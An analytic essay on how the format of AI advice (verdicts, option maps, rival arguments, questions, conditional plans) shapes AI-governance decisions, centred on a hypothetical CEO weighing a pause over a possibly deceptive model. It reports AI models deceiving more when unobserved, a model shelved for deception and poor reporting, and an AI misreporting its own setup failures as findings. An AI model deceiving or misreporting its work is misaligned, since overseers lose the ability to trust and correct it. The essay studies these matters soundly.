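# Verdicts, options and questions: how the format of AI advice affects human judgment on AI governance

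## Six ways an AI can answer the same governance question

People who make decisions about artificial intelligence, such as the heads of AI laboratories, ministers, legislators and their staff, now put many of their questions to AI systems. A system can recommend a course of action, set out the options, argue opposing sides or reply with questions. The *format* of advice is how a system delivers it, as distinct from the information it contains. Depending on the format, the same facts can give a reader an instruction to follow or a problem to think through, and it is far from obvious which leads to better decisions.

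The practice has already caused some embarrassment in Washington. In June 2026 the words "Claude responded", a trace of Anthropic's chatbot, appeared in the summary of a defence bill. Representative Anna Paulina Luna defended the use of AI, saying that "most staff use it", according to IBTimes UK's *'Most Staff Use It'* (2026). In October Democratic lawmakers questioned President Trump's reported reliance on a privately controlled chatbot in foreign policy and warned that its answers could be inaccurate or manipulated, according to Digital Journal's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

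A harder, hypothetical case comes from *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In it, the chief executive of a leading AI company writes to a chatbot. The safety team has seen odd behaviour in the company's latest model but can neither prove nor rule out that the model is systematically deceptive. The team recommends pausing further capability development until the company has better interpretability tools, which show what goes on inside a model. Two competitors are rumoured to be close behind, and the chief executive hears that neither is pausing. The chief executive ends by claiming that the company's safety culture is "no doubt" better than theirs.

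The chief executive begins with a need to "think through a difficult situation" and then describes the situation without asking a question, so the AI has to choose the format of its answer.

### The pause question in six formats

A *verdict* is an output that says what to do or which answer is right, with or without reasons. Here it might run:

> Pause capability development for 90 days and move the freed staff to interpretability. Your safety team cannot rule out deception, and a deceptive model gets harder to catch as it gets more capable. Understanding the model you have built matters more than a few months' lead.

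A *decision map* sets out the options and what the choice between them depends on, without choosing one. It has three parts besides the list of options. A *crux* is a question whose answer would change which option is best. A *value premise* is a judgment about what matters and how much, which a conclusion depends on. A *conditional analysis* is a statement of the form "if X holds, option A is better; if not, option B".

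> You could continue as planned, continue but keep the model away from users, pause for a fixed term, or offer to pause if both rivals do. The best option depends on the answers to two questions. Can your present tools distinguish a deceptive model from a clumsy one? Would your rivals carry on if you paused? If the tools cannot and the rivals would stop, a pause is better. If the tools can and the rivals would carry on, continuing under close monitoring is better. In the mixed cases, the choice depends on how much risk of catastrophe you would accept to keep a more careful company in front.

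*Rival cases* are arguments for different options, each as strong as its writer can make it. The reader judges between them.

> The case for pausing is that the people who know this model best cannot tell you it is honest. If it is dishonest, further training may only teach it to hide that better, and no competitor can force you to build on something you do not understand. The case for continuing is that the team has anomalies but no proof. If you stop, two companies with weaker safeguards take the lead, and your safety researchers lose the chance to study the models that most need study.

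An AI that answers with *questions* leaves the analysis to the person who has to decide.

> What would the safety team have to find for you to pause without further argument? Who told you your rivals are not pausing, and how would that person know? If a competitor praised its own safety culture in the words you just used, would you believe it? Who on your board is likely to disagree with you, and has that person seen the test results?

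A *conditional plan* sets out now what the company will do later. It relies on *signposts*, which are observable signs, named in advance, that show which scenario is unfolding. A *trigger* is the signpost value at which a planned action starts. In the following answer, the rate of false reports is a signpost and one in a thousand is its trigger. Both are placeholders, and a real plan would need reasons for choosing them.

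> Continue training for now, but give the model no new internal permissions. Have the safety team measure each week how often the model falsely reports its own actions. If it does so in more than one session in a thousand, stop training that day, and resume only when an outside team has explained the cause. If either rival announces a pause, convene the board within 48 hours.

The *structured worksheet* comes from *structured analytic techniques*, which are fixed procedures developed for intelligence analysts to set out their reasoning in visible steps. In one common kind of worksheet, the analyst checks each finding against every possible explanation for it. The findings below are invented.

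| Finding | The model deceives | The model is careless | The tests are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreports some of its actions | fits | fits | fits |
| It misreports more often when nobody seems to be checking | fits | does not fit | does not fit |
| The false reports vanish when testers reword the task | fits poorly | fits | fits |

The first row looks alarming but doesn't help tell the explanations apart. The second would be worth a week of the safety team's time. But the worksheet only helps establish what the anomalies are. Somebody still has to answer the chief executive's question of whether to pause.

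These formats overlap. The conditional plan above contains a provisional verdict ("continue for now"), and the third question in the list is leading. People already propose tools built around a single format. *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a series that Forethought helped to create, includes sketches of "scenario planning on tap", automated briefings that prepare the relevant facts for a decision, and a "Socratic coach" that helps people reflect on tricky situations.

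### What Forethought proposed

According to his Forethought staff page, *Tom Davidson*, the note's only author is Davidson, a senior research fellow who was previously a research scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute. He drafted a passage for the kind of document in which an AI company sets out how its models should behave. The two best-known examples are Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's model spec, and *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) traces the current interest in the character of AI systems to them.

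In the draft, the AI is "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". It should often ask clarifying questions first. When a user presents two options, it should look for others. It may point out biases if it frames them as ones anyone in the same position would face. When a decision is unusually consequential, it should ask whether the process matches the stakes, that is, whether the person should decide quickly, alone and on the present information. If it raises a moral consideration the user did not ask about, it should do so openly, with a phrase such as "One thing that I'll flag separately". It should state disagreement once, give the reason and move on.

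An AI can still give a verdict. Under the draft text, a user who asks for a recommendation and has supplied enough context should get one. Davidson is also wary of an AI that reframes everything. His test is whether the user would be thankful for the reframing, at the time or in hindsight.

His ideal answer to the pause question still withholds the verdict. The AI opens by admitting that it cannot tell the chief executive what the right answer is, and grants that both sides of the dilemma are real. It then offers more options. The company could publish its findings together with its reasons for not pausing. The chief executive could call the other chief executives, because the rumours may be wrong and the rivals may privately have the same worries. The company could take the matter to government, or it could pause for 90 days on stated criteria and then reassess. The AI next discusses the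 biases, asks the chief executive to name a red line, and suggests bringing in the board, outside auditors and people likely to disagree. Near the end it asks how the chief executive is holding up.

This answer is a decision map with questions attached and a small conditional plan inside it. It is less even-handed than its opening suggests, because every bias it lists pushes towards continuing: the flattering belief about safety culture, the momentum of years of work, and the dislike of losing to competitors. A safety team can have biases too, such as a fear of blame that makes every anomaly look serious, but the answer leaves these out. Davidson may well be right about which biases are stronger in a chief executive. Still, a reader could finish the answer with a fair idea of what the AI would prefer, although it contains no recommendation.

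In another of Davidson's scenarios, the format changes mid-conversation. A senior executive at OpenAI is about to meet four teams that all want more computing power for the next three months, and asks the AI how to divide it. Ideally, the AI first questions whether lobbying in a meeting is a sensible way to make such an important decision. The executive replies that there is no time for a long process. The AI then says it leans towards "a meaningful increase for alignment" (the work of making AI systems behave as intended), and discloses that this is partly because of the benefits to society and not only the company's near-term priorities. When the executive dismisses the alignment team's worries as science fiction, the AI objects and then helps word an honest case for a small allocation. Davidson would thus have the AI begin with the process and give a verdict when the user needs one.

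He also put his scenarios to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On the pause question he rated the responses "fairly bad". The models mostly analysed the strategic situation in too much detail and advised on what to do, and they rarely challenged the process or pointed out biases. On computing power he found them too opinionated and too focused on the attached document. They did better in the scenario where a legislative aide asks which health bills a senator should prioritise. A couple of them noted, though only in passing, that a politically unrewarding bill on pandemic preparedness could matter a great deal.

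This evidence is thin. Davidson spent a couple of days on the note, which he calls exploratory, and he describes its conclusions as very tentative. It covers four scenarios, and one person wrote the prompts and the ideal answers, then judged the models against them. Newer models have since replaced the ones he tried. Most importantly, no chief executive used any of the answers to make a decision. The comparison therefore shows how the models' answers tended to differ from the ones Davidson preferred, but not whether his preferred answers would lead to better decisions, which would be difficult to test.

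### Why outcomes cannot check the advice

OpenAI has faced similar decisions in practice. In early August 2026 the company announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Davidson's imaginary safety team used nearly the same words, but about deception rather than hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after this finding and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and, by its own account, restarted a large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Here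 too, the rival was not pausing. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted.

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it did not reliably keep to what users had asked for and permitted, and because it fell short in how it reported its work to them. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* includes her statement and the Wall Street Journal's report that the model had shown more deception than its predecessor. OpenAI was deciding whether to release a model, whereas Davidson's chief executive has to decide about development. OpenAI's decision was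 also somewhat easier, because its tests had found a shortfall and not merely failed to rule one out.

Nobody will ever observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra to users in October, so it is hard to tell whether the company was right not to. Suppose an AI system had advised OpenAI to shelve the model, and nothing bad happened afterwards. That outcome would be equally consistent with the model being dangerous and with it being harmless. A release without incident would not have shown that releasing it was the right decision either, since a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of disaster turns out well nine times in ten.

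Luck would average out over many similar decisions, but the number needed is too many to be practical. Suppose one adviser's approvals carry a 5% risk of disaster and another's carry a 10% risk. An observer would need about 150 comparable decisions to tell them apart by results alone, even accepting a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm and a one-in-five chance of missing the worse adviser. No chief executive makes 150 decisions like this one, and several of them would end in disaster.

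Delay makes the problem worse, because the consequences of a pause, such as a lost lead, a rival's accident or a new law, may take years to appear. By then, many other events will have contributed to them, and the models that gave the advice will be long out of service.

Even a complete record of consequences would not settle the question, because the answer also depends on values. Two advisers can agree on every probability in the pause case and still disagree about whether to pause if one cares more about a small chance of catastrophe and the other cares more about who leads the field. How likely deception must be to justify a pause depends on how they weigh these concerns, and no later event can show that the weighting was mistaken.

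Parts of the advice can still be checked. "Your rivals will not pause" is a forecast that will prove true or false within months. An interpretability team can test whether its tools catch a model deliberately trained to deceive. But the step from such facts to "pause" or "continue" can't be checked in the same way.

### Deference, reliance and understanding

If we cannot use results to judge the advice, we can look at how it affects the person who receives it. *Deference* means adopting an answer because the AI gave it, without judging its grounds. A chief executive who pauses because the chatbot recommended it, and cannot explain the reasons for the recommendation, has deferred, even if pausing was right.

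*Over-reliance* is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting AI advice that is right. Applying either term requires knowing the correct answer. An experimenter who sets arithmetic problems or shows X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis can count both errors, but nobody can count them for the pause question. Researchers could still study deference on that question, at least in principle, by asking decision-makers for their reasons and checking whether they have any.

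*Strategic understanding* is a decision-maker's ability to explain a decision, say what would change it, and adapt it without help. If a rival releases a stronger model on day 40 of the company's 90-day pause, a chief executive with strategic understanding can work out whether the reasons for pausing still hold. One without it has to go back to the chatbot, and will have to do so again the next time circumstances change.

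Each of the six formats has serious advocates, and their disagreements come down to three questions that evidence could help to decide. The first is whether leaving out the verdict reduces deference, which experimenters have tested directly, or whether people simply defer to whatever the AI lists first or describes most warmly. The second is whether an *options paper*, which lists a decision-maker's possible choices with their merits and drawbacks, can be neutral when somebody has to pick the options and word them. The third is whether decision-makers who work with AI advice keep their own strategic understanding, and whether any format protects it. Most of the experiments on these questions gave lay people small tasks with known answers, a very different situation from that of a chief executive with an anomalous model and two competitors.

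## The case for giving a verdict

The simplest argument for a verdict is that a training run continues while the company's chief executive is still deciding whether to pause it, even though nobody has weighed that option and chosen it. Leaders have little time for each decision, they have to act anyway, and a board, a parliament or a court may later ask them to account for what they did. If an adviser ends with "it depends on how much risk you would accept", the leader, who has the least time, still has to do the hardest part of the work.

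Withholding a verdict can also do harm. Suppose the AI has read every log from the safety team's tests and is nearly sure that the model is deceptive. If it lists four options without recommending one, the chief executive may pick a worse one than the AI would have picked. Most people would think badly of a doctor who read a scan and then only listed the options. If the chief executive alone would choose well in six cases out of ten, and the AI in eight, then withholding the verdict could mean two fewer good decisions in ten. The argument fails if the AI would choose well less often than the chief executive.

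An adviser who doesn't state a conclusion may still have one. For example, the list of biases in Forethought's ideal answer to the pause question revealed a preference. A chief executive can argue with "pause for 90 days" much more easily than with a choice of emphasis.

A verdict is also easier to check. It commits the adviser to factual claims that others can test, even if the outcome of the decision proves little. An auditor can also check a verdict without knowing any outcome, by submitting the same case twice, once as if from Anthropic and once as if from OpenAI, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The same test works on a decision map, but the auditor then has to judge whether one map favors an option more strongly than the other does, and people will disagree about that.

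### Bottom line up front

Armed forces have long preferred to hear the conclusion first. The US Army's regulation on correspondence tells writers to open with the main point, a convention known as "bottom line up front", or BLUF. A BLUF memo on the pause question would open with "Recommend a 90-day pause in capability training, starting Monday" and then give the background. Readers know from the first sentence what the writer wants and can test each later paragraph against it. The convention also requires writers to reach a view before they start the memo.

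American intelligence agencies have a similar rule. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their analytic standards, requires a clear main message up front, and the agencies' formal estimates open with a list of "key judgments". These judgments normally concern what is true or likely to happen. Analysts may tell a president that a foreign government is probably building a weapon, but by long custom they leave it to others to recommend a response.

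An AI that tells the chief executive "the model is probably deceptive" has answered a question of fact, on which it may well know more than its reader. If it also says "pause", it has taken a position on how much risk is acceptable. The intelligence convention supports only the factual conclusion. The army convention also covers recommendations, but the staff officer who makes one belongs to the chain of command and is accountable for it, which a chatbot cannot be. Both conventions show only what busy institutions find convenient, and neither is evidence that leaders decide better when the conclusion comes first.

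### The pressure for a single number

According to a story that circulates among economists, an adviser once gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a likely range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, retells the story in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018) to illustrate the pressure on advisers to sound surer than they are. He had already named the result in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011). He means "incredible" literally. Analysts base exact predictions about a policy on assumptions they cannot support, so nobody has good reason to believe the predictions.

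Manski's main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what American bills would cost. In March 2010 the CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that President Obama's health care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. In 2017 they estimated that a bill to repeal part of it would reduce deficits by a further $337 billion. Neither estimate came with a range, though in 2017 the CBO did warn that its figure was uncertain. The economist Alan Auerbach had written in 1996 that estimates of the revenue from tax changes were often so uncertain that an honest analyst could report twice the published figure or half of it. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the CBO, told Manski that he expected Congress to be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty in its official predictions. Manski wants the CBO to publish a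 low and a high figure for each bill, and a single number between them if the law demands one.

A government that uses several chatbots could also face what Manski calls "dueling certitudes", which are contradictory predictions from analysts who start from different assumptions. One minister's chatbot might predict that a licensing law will drive AI companies abroad, and another's that it will attract them. If neither chatbot lists its assumptions, the ministers can only discuss which one to believe. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) finds this pattern, among others, in American arguments about climate change. It recommends acknowledging the uncertainty, which should make the conversation more productive, though it would not end disagreement about science or values.

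Manski looked for evidence that people cannot cope with uncertainty but found little, which weakens the claim that leaders need false certainty. Clinical psychologists describe an "intolerance of uncertainty" as part of generalised anxiety disorder, but surveys suggest that only 3% to 7% of people ever have the disorder. In experiments, people tend to give ranges that are too narrow, but this does not show that they are unable to use a range.

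Few researchers have put such questions to officials, but *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering information, than those who received them in words. This suggests that officials can use uncertainty when an adviser states it precisely, at least in hypothetical scenarios. The experiments did not compare a single recommendation with a list of options, so they do not show which of these officials would use better.

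### A verdict without false certainty

Manski objects to false precision about the world, not to verdicts. An adviser can be unsure what is true and still recommend an action. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that a policymaker can choose sensibly among policies without first accepting one of several theories that fit the evidence. To see how this works in the pause question, suppose that each option has a value between 0 (the worst possible result) and 100 (the best), depending on whether the model is deceptive. The numbers are invented.

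| Option | Value if the model is deceptive | Value if the model is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 |
| Pause for 90 days | 60 | 85 |
| Pause indefinitely | 80 | 65 |

An adviser who pretends to know whether the model is honest or deceptive looks at only one column. This adviser will tell the company to continue if the model is honest and to pause indefinitely if it is deceptive. The 90-day pause is not the best option in either column, so this adviser will never recommend it, even though it may be the most sensible choice when the company doesn't know which column applies. Manski makes the general point that people who act as if they knew the truth will never give anything up to get information, and will never diversify.

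An adviser who admits the uncertainty needs a rule for choosing, and reasonable rules lead to different choices. Under "maximin", the adviser picks the option whose worst result is least bad, which here is the indefinite pause, because it never falls below 65. Under "minimax regret", the adviser measures how far each option falls short of the best one in each column, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. That is the 90-day pause, which falls short by at most 20, compared with 35 for the indefinite pause and 80 for continuing. An adviser who maximises expected value also needs a probability of deception. Continuing is best if that probability is below 20%, the 90-day pause is best between 20% and 50%, and the indefinite pause is best above 50%.

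The adviser can reach each of these verdicts without claiming false certainty. But the choice of rule is a value premise, and so are many of the judgments behind the numbers in the table. A chief executive who receives only "pause for 90 days" sees none of these premises.

Sometimes the shortcut of acting on one assumption does no damage, and Manski derives a condition for this. Let α be the probability that the assumption is true. Let w* be the value of the best option if it is true, and w′ the value of the second-best, on a scale from 0 to 1. Weighing up the other possibilities can then improve the expected result by at most:

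αw′ + (1 − α) − αw*

In the table, an adviser who assumes the model is honest has w* = 1 and w′ = 0.85. The expression falls to zero once α reaches about 87%. Above that level, the adviser can say "continue", because further analysis would not change the answer.

The threshold rises with the stakes. If the worst result is a catastrophe, the scale has to stretch to include it, and the loss from pausing an honest model for 90 days might shrink from 15 points to 1. The adviser would then need to be 99% sure the model is honest before taking the shortcut. A bare verdict is therefore good enough for many everyday business decisions, but rarely for those where a mistake could be catastrophic.

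### What leaders say they ask

Leaders who have talked about their use of chatbots do not usually describe asking for a verdict. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat, quite often for a second opinion, as Min (2025) reported for Euronews. He asked for precedents and counterarguments, with questions like "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?", quoted by Danh (2025) in *AI in government?*. After the interview drew criticism, his spokesman said that the questions were general and that no sensitive information went into the chatbots, according to the news agency UNN.

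Peter Kyle's case is unusual because his questions became public. In March 2025 New Scientist published ChatGPT records from Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which it had obtained under freedom of information law. He had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and which podcasts he should appear on. His department said that the chatbot was no substitute for advice from officials. According to Business Insider, Major General William Taylor, the commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters in October 2025 that he and "Chat" had become close, and that he was using AI to work on how he makes decisions.

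Apart from Kyle's podcast question, in which he asked for a recommendation but not a strategic one, these cases give little support to the idea that leaders want an AI to tell them what to do. They are also weak evidence against it, because a politician who had followed a chatbot's verdict would have good reason not to say so. In *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, Tavares (2025) responded to Kristersson's interview by arguing that voters expect their leaders to weigh evidence and make judgment calls, not outsource decisions to algorithms. UNN put the complaint "We didn't vote for ChatGPT" in its headline, and after such a reaction a leader can comfortably admit to little more than seeking "a second opinion".

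The spokesman's reassurance also raises a practical problem, because an AI that receives only general questions lacks the facts specific to a decision, such as what a coalition partner will tolerate or what the intelligence services have found. It can still offer useful precedents, but a verdict would be little more than a guess. Governments could solve this by giving secure systems access to confidential files, though ministers would also find a better-informed AI harder to overrule.

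### How much weight the verdict deserves

The argument that an AI does harm by withholding its verdict assumes that the AI knows better, which needs evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has run a relevant test on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. It stresses that this is still a failure, since a manager would have rejected the work on every one of those tasks or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis,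 than on tasks that called for judgment.

One of the mistakes would be dangerous in an adviser. In a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, though its own faulty setup had caused them. A minister who received only the conclusion, perhaps that current models are too weak to need regulation, could not have noticed the error.

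The problem persisted in newer models. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

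A verdict depends heavily on picking out what matters. If the safety team has recorded 40 anomalies, somebody has to decide which three should determine whether to pause, and an AI that picks the wrong three may still defend its answer very well. The models also prefer their own work, so a chief executive cannot rely on the same model to review its recommendation.

These tests still fall well short of measuring strategic advice. Epoch's staff knew what good work looked like for each task, and nobody has a comparable standard for the pause question. An Epoch employee may also be the wrong comparison, because a minister who has to vote in the morning is choosing between the AI, a tired aide and no advice. AI predictions can raise people's accuracy on tasks with known answers.

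*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives a more favourable account of the same model. Ethan Mollick used Fable 5.2 extensively before its launch and considers it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He still found important areas where it falls well behind people, but says these gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer consist of simple errors and invented facts. Verdicts should therefore be better on average, but leaders will find it harder to tell when to distrust one. An earlier study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, also found, tentatively, that such work was challenging for the leading systems. The evidence so far gives leaders better reason to trust an AI's answer to a narrow, well-specified question than its choice of which question matters most.

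### Conditions, dissent and waiting for a request

One way to keep the benefits of a verdict is to attach to it what a leader would need in order to reject it. For the pause question, such an answer might run:

> I would pause for 90 days. I think there is about a 65% chance that this is better than continuing under close monitoring. I am assuming you would give up some of your lead to avoid a small risk of building on a deceptive model. The best argument against pausing is that your rivals have weaker safeguards and will use the time. I would resume early if your tools catch nine in ten models that testers have trained to deceive.

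Critics object to verdicts mainly because they shift judgment from the leader to the machine. This format partly addresses that objection, because a chief executive needs no technical knowledge to reply "I would not give up our lead for that" and set the recommendation aside for a good reason. The recommendation's last sentence also lets the company change course without going back to the AI. But the AI has still decided which evidence mattered, a step Epoch's models struggled with. The 65% figure also calls for caution. Researchers can check an AI's probabilities against hundreds of forecasts with known outcomes, but a good record on those forecasts does not guarantee a good one on decisions like this.

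Intelligence agencies have long attached dissents to their verdicts, with mixed results. In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Their estimate included two dissents that turned out to be right. The State Department's analysts found the case unconvincing, and the Energy Department doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for the programme. President George W. Bush cited the tubes in his State of the Union address the following January but didn't mention the dispute.

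Those dissenters had at least reached their own view of the evidence. When one AI writes both the verdict and the argument against it, any fact it overlooked will be missing from both. A company could ask a different developer's model to write the dissent, which would help to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. A hurried reader may still stop at "pause for 90 days", and the bottom-line-up-front convention makes that easy.

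The other compromise is to give a verdict only on request, as in Forethought's draft text. The leader then decides whether to hear the AI's view, and can think the problem through first. The AI could go further and show its verdict only after the leader records a provisional choice.

If the AI waits to be asked for a verdict, leaders can think alone first, but those with little time will ask early. A chief executive who asks "so what should I do?" in the first minute is as likely to defer as one who received the answer unasked. A leader who feels sure of the answer, meanwhile, may never ask, and may be the one who most needs to hear that the AI disagrees. Forethought's draft would partly address this by making the AI more willing to disagree when the stakes are high, but the AI would then have to judge when a leader's mistake is serious enough to justify a verdict nobody asked for.

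## The case for mapping options, cruxes and values

With a decision map, the AI works out what a choice depends on and the leader makes the choice, so the AI mostly doesn't have to judge when to volunteer a verdict. Much of the argument for this division of work comes from research on decision aids for experts such as doctors, who have tended either to ignore a machine's recommendations or to follow them too readily.

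### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always gives you an answer, even when unsure, then gives reasons for it. Prudence asks what you are proposing, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. This is weak evidence of what people would use, because Miller also cites experiments in which participants least liked the designs that made them think hardest.

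Most decision aids work like Bluster. The system recommends an answer and then explains it, usually with reasons for the recommended option and against the others. A user who finds the reasons unconvincing gets no help in working out whether another option is right. Miller's alternative, which he calls "evaluative AI", runs in a different order:

1. The system filters out the unlikely options and leaves a short list, without recommending one.
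2. The person chooses a hypothesis from the list, or adds one.
3. The system gives the evidence for and against that hypothesis, however likely or unlikely it seems.
4. The person examines other hypotheses in the same way, or asks how two of them compare.
5. The person decides, and records the evidence that counted and the reasons for rejecting the alternatives.

Miller illustrates this with a prototype for diagnosing skin lesions. The system highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. When the doctor chooses basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a working version that shows how strongly each visual feature counts for or against the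 diagnosis the user has picked. On 140 test images, the models behind it classified lesions about as accurately as ordinary image-recognition models, so showing the evidence did not reduce accuracy much. The team left it to later work to test whether the system helps dermatologists.

A balanced list of options may not be enough. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Forethought's chief executive might therefore do better on the pause question by starting from a provisional belief, such as "the model is only careless", and asking the AI for the strongest evidence against it.

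Whether to pause depends on values as well as facts, whereas a diagnosis is true or false regardless of what the doctor prefers. In comparing decision aids, Miller concedes that evaluative AI does not help people work out what matters to those affected, so a decision map has to provide that help.

### How far a finding should move a belief

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put numbers on the third step with a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, it is:

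log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The fraction, called the "likelihood ratio", is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the evidence is irrelevant. The weight equals the change in the logarithm of the odds, so it measures how far the evidence should move someone who already had an opinion.

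Suppose the chief executive initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is deceptive, or odds of 1 to 9. The safety team then finds that the model misreports its actions more often when nobody seems to be checking. If a deceptive model would show this pattern 60% of the time and an honest one 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the original odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, so the chief executive should now put the chance of deception at 25%.

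Because the weights are logarithms, they can be added together, but only if the findings are independent. A second, independent finding of equal strength would bring the odds to 9 to 9, or a probability of 50%. Le and colleagues assume independence in their model, but that assumption will often be false in a safety investigation, because one team has used one set of tools on one AI model. If a fault in the monitoring software produced both findings, the second adds almost no evidence, and an AI that adds the weights anyway will make the model under investigation look far more suspicious than it is.

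The denominator also needs care, because "not deceptive" covers a careless model and a faulty test, which could produce the pattern at very different rates. The AI should therefore list the innocent explanations it considered.

Le and colleagues let the user adjust each weight for importance. A doctor can set the weight of dense hair in a skin image to zero, because hair may sway the model but has no bearing on the diagnosis. A safety researcher who knows that a logging bug caused one of the false reports could delete that report in the same way and see what remains. She could not do that if she were told only that the chance of deception is 25%.

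### From a probability to a decision

Evidence can help the chief executive estimate how likely deception is, but not how likely it must be to justify a pause. Let p be the probability that the model is deceptive, C the cost of pausing, L the loss if the company carries on with a deceptive model, and r the share of that loss a pause would avert.

Continuing has an expected loss of pL. Pausing costs C whether or not the model is deceptive, and leaves whatever part of the loss it fails to avert, so its expected loss is C + p(1 − r)L. Pausing is better when:

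C + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to:

p > C / (rL)

With C = 10, L = 200 and r = 0.5, the threshold is 10 / 100, or 10%. With L = 80 and the others unchanged, it is 10 / 40, or 25%. Two directors who both believe there is a 15% chance of deception should therefore vote differently if one puts the loss at 200 and the other at 80. The same formula fits the invented values used in the case for a verdict to compare continuing with a 90-day pause. Those values imply C = 15, L = 100 and r = 0.75, which gives the same 20% threshold as before.

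In this calculation, p is an empirical crux because more testing could move it across the threshold. The size of L relative to C is a value premise, but it also depends on empirical predictions about what a deceptive model would do and how far rivals would get in 90 days.

The verdict "pause" does not show p or L. An adviser could reach it with p at 12% and L at 200, or with p at 30% and L at 80. The first adviser is less worried about the model but thinks the damage would be worse. A director who shares the first adviser's values but has seen evidence that deception is very unlikely has good reason to object, but cannot know that from the verdict alone.

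The formula also draws attention to r, which is easy to forget when arguing about whether the model is deceptive. If the company has no plan for the 90 days and a pause would avert only a twentieth of the loss, the threshold rises to 100%, so even certainty of deception would not justify this pause. The chief executive should then ask the interpretability team what it would do with the time.

There is also debate about how much would be lost by pausing. In October 2026 Forethought published *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, which argues that the United States could probably slow the most advanced AI without losing too much, because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' head start. A company's position could be quite different, but if its lead also rests on computing power that its rivals cannot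 quickly match, C is smaller and the threshold for pausing falls.

### Finding a crux and stating a value premise

An AI can search for cruxes by varying one input at a time over its plausible range and checking whether the best option changes. Suppose its central estimates are p = 15%, C = 10, L = 200 and r = 0.5, which make pausing the best option. The ranges below are invented.

| Input | Plausible range | Threshold for pausing | Does the best option change? |
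|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of deception (p) | 5% to 30% | 10% | yes, if p is below 10% |
| Cost of pausing (C) | 8 to 12 | 8% to 12% | no |
| Share of loss averted (r) | 0.2 to 0.8 | 25% to 6% | yes, if r is below a third |
| Loss from deception (L) | 80 to 400 | 25% to 5% | yes, if L is below about 133 |

The exact cost of the pause is not a crux here, although a board could easily spend hours debating it. However, varying one input at a time can miss combinations that matter. Neither a cost of 12 nor a loss of 150 changes the answer by itself, but together they raise the threshold to 16% and make continuing better. The AI should therefore test pairs of inputs too.

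Manski's objection to false precision applies to these numbers, since nobody can defend a loss of 200 over one of 180. But a threshold requires less precision than a forecast. If every credible estimate of p lies between 30% and 60%, pausing is the better option whether the loss is 80 or 200.

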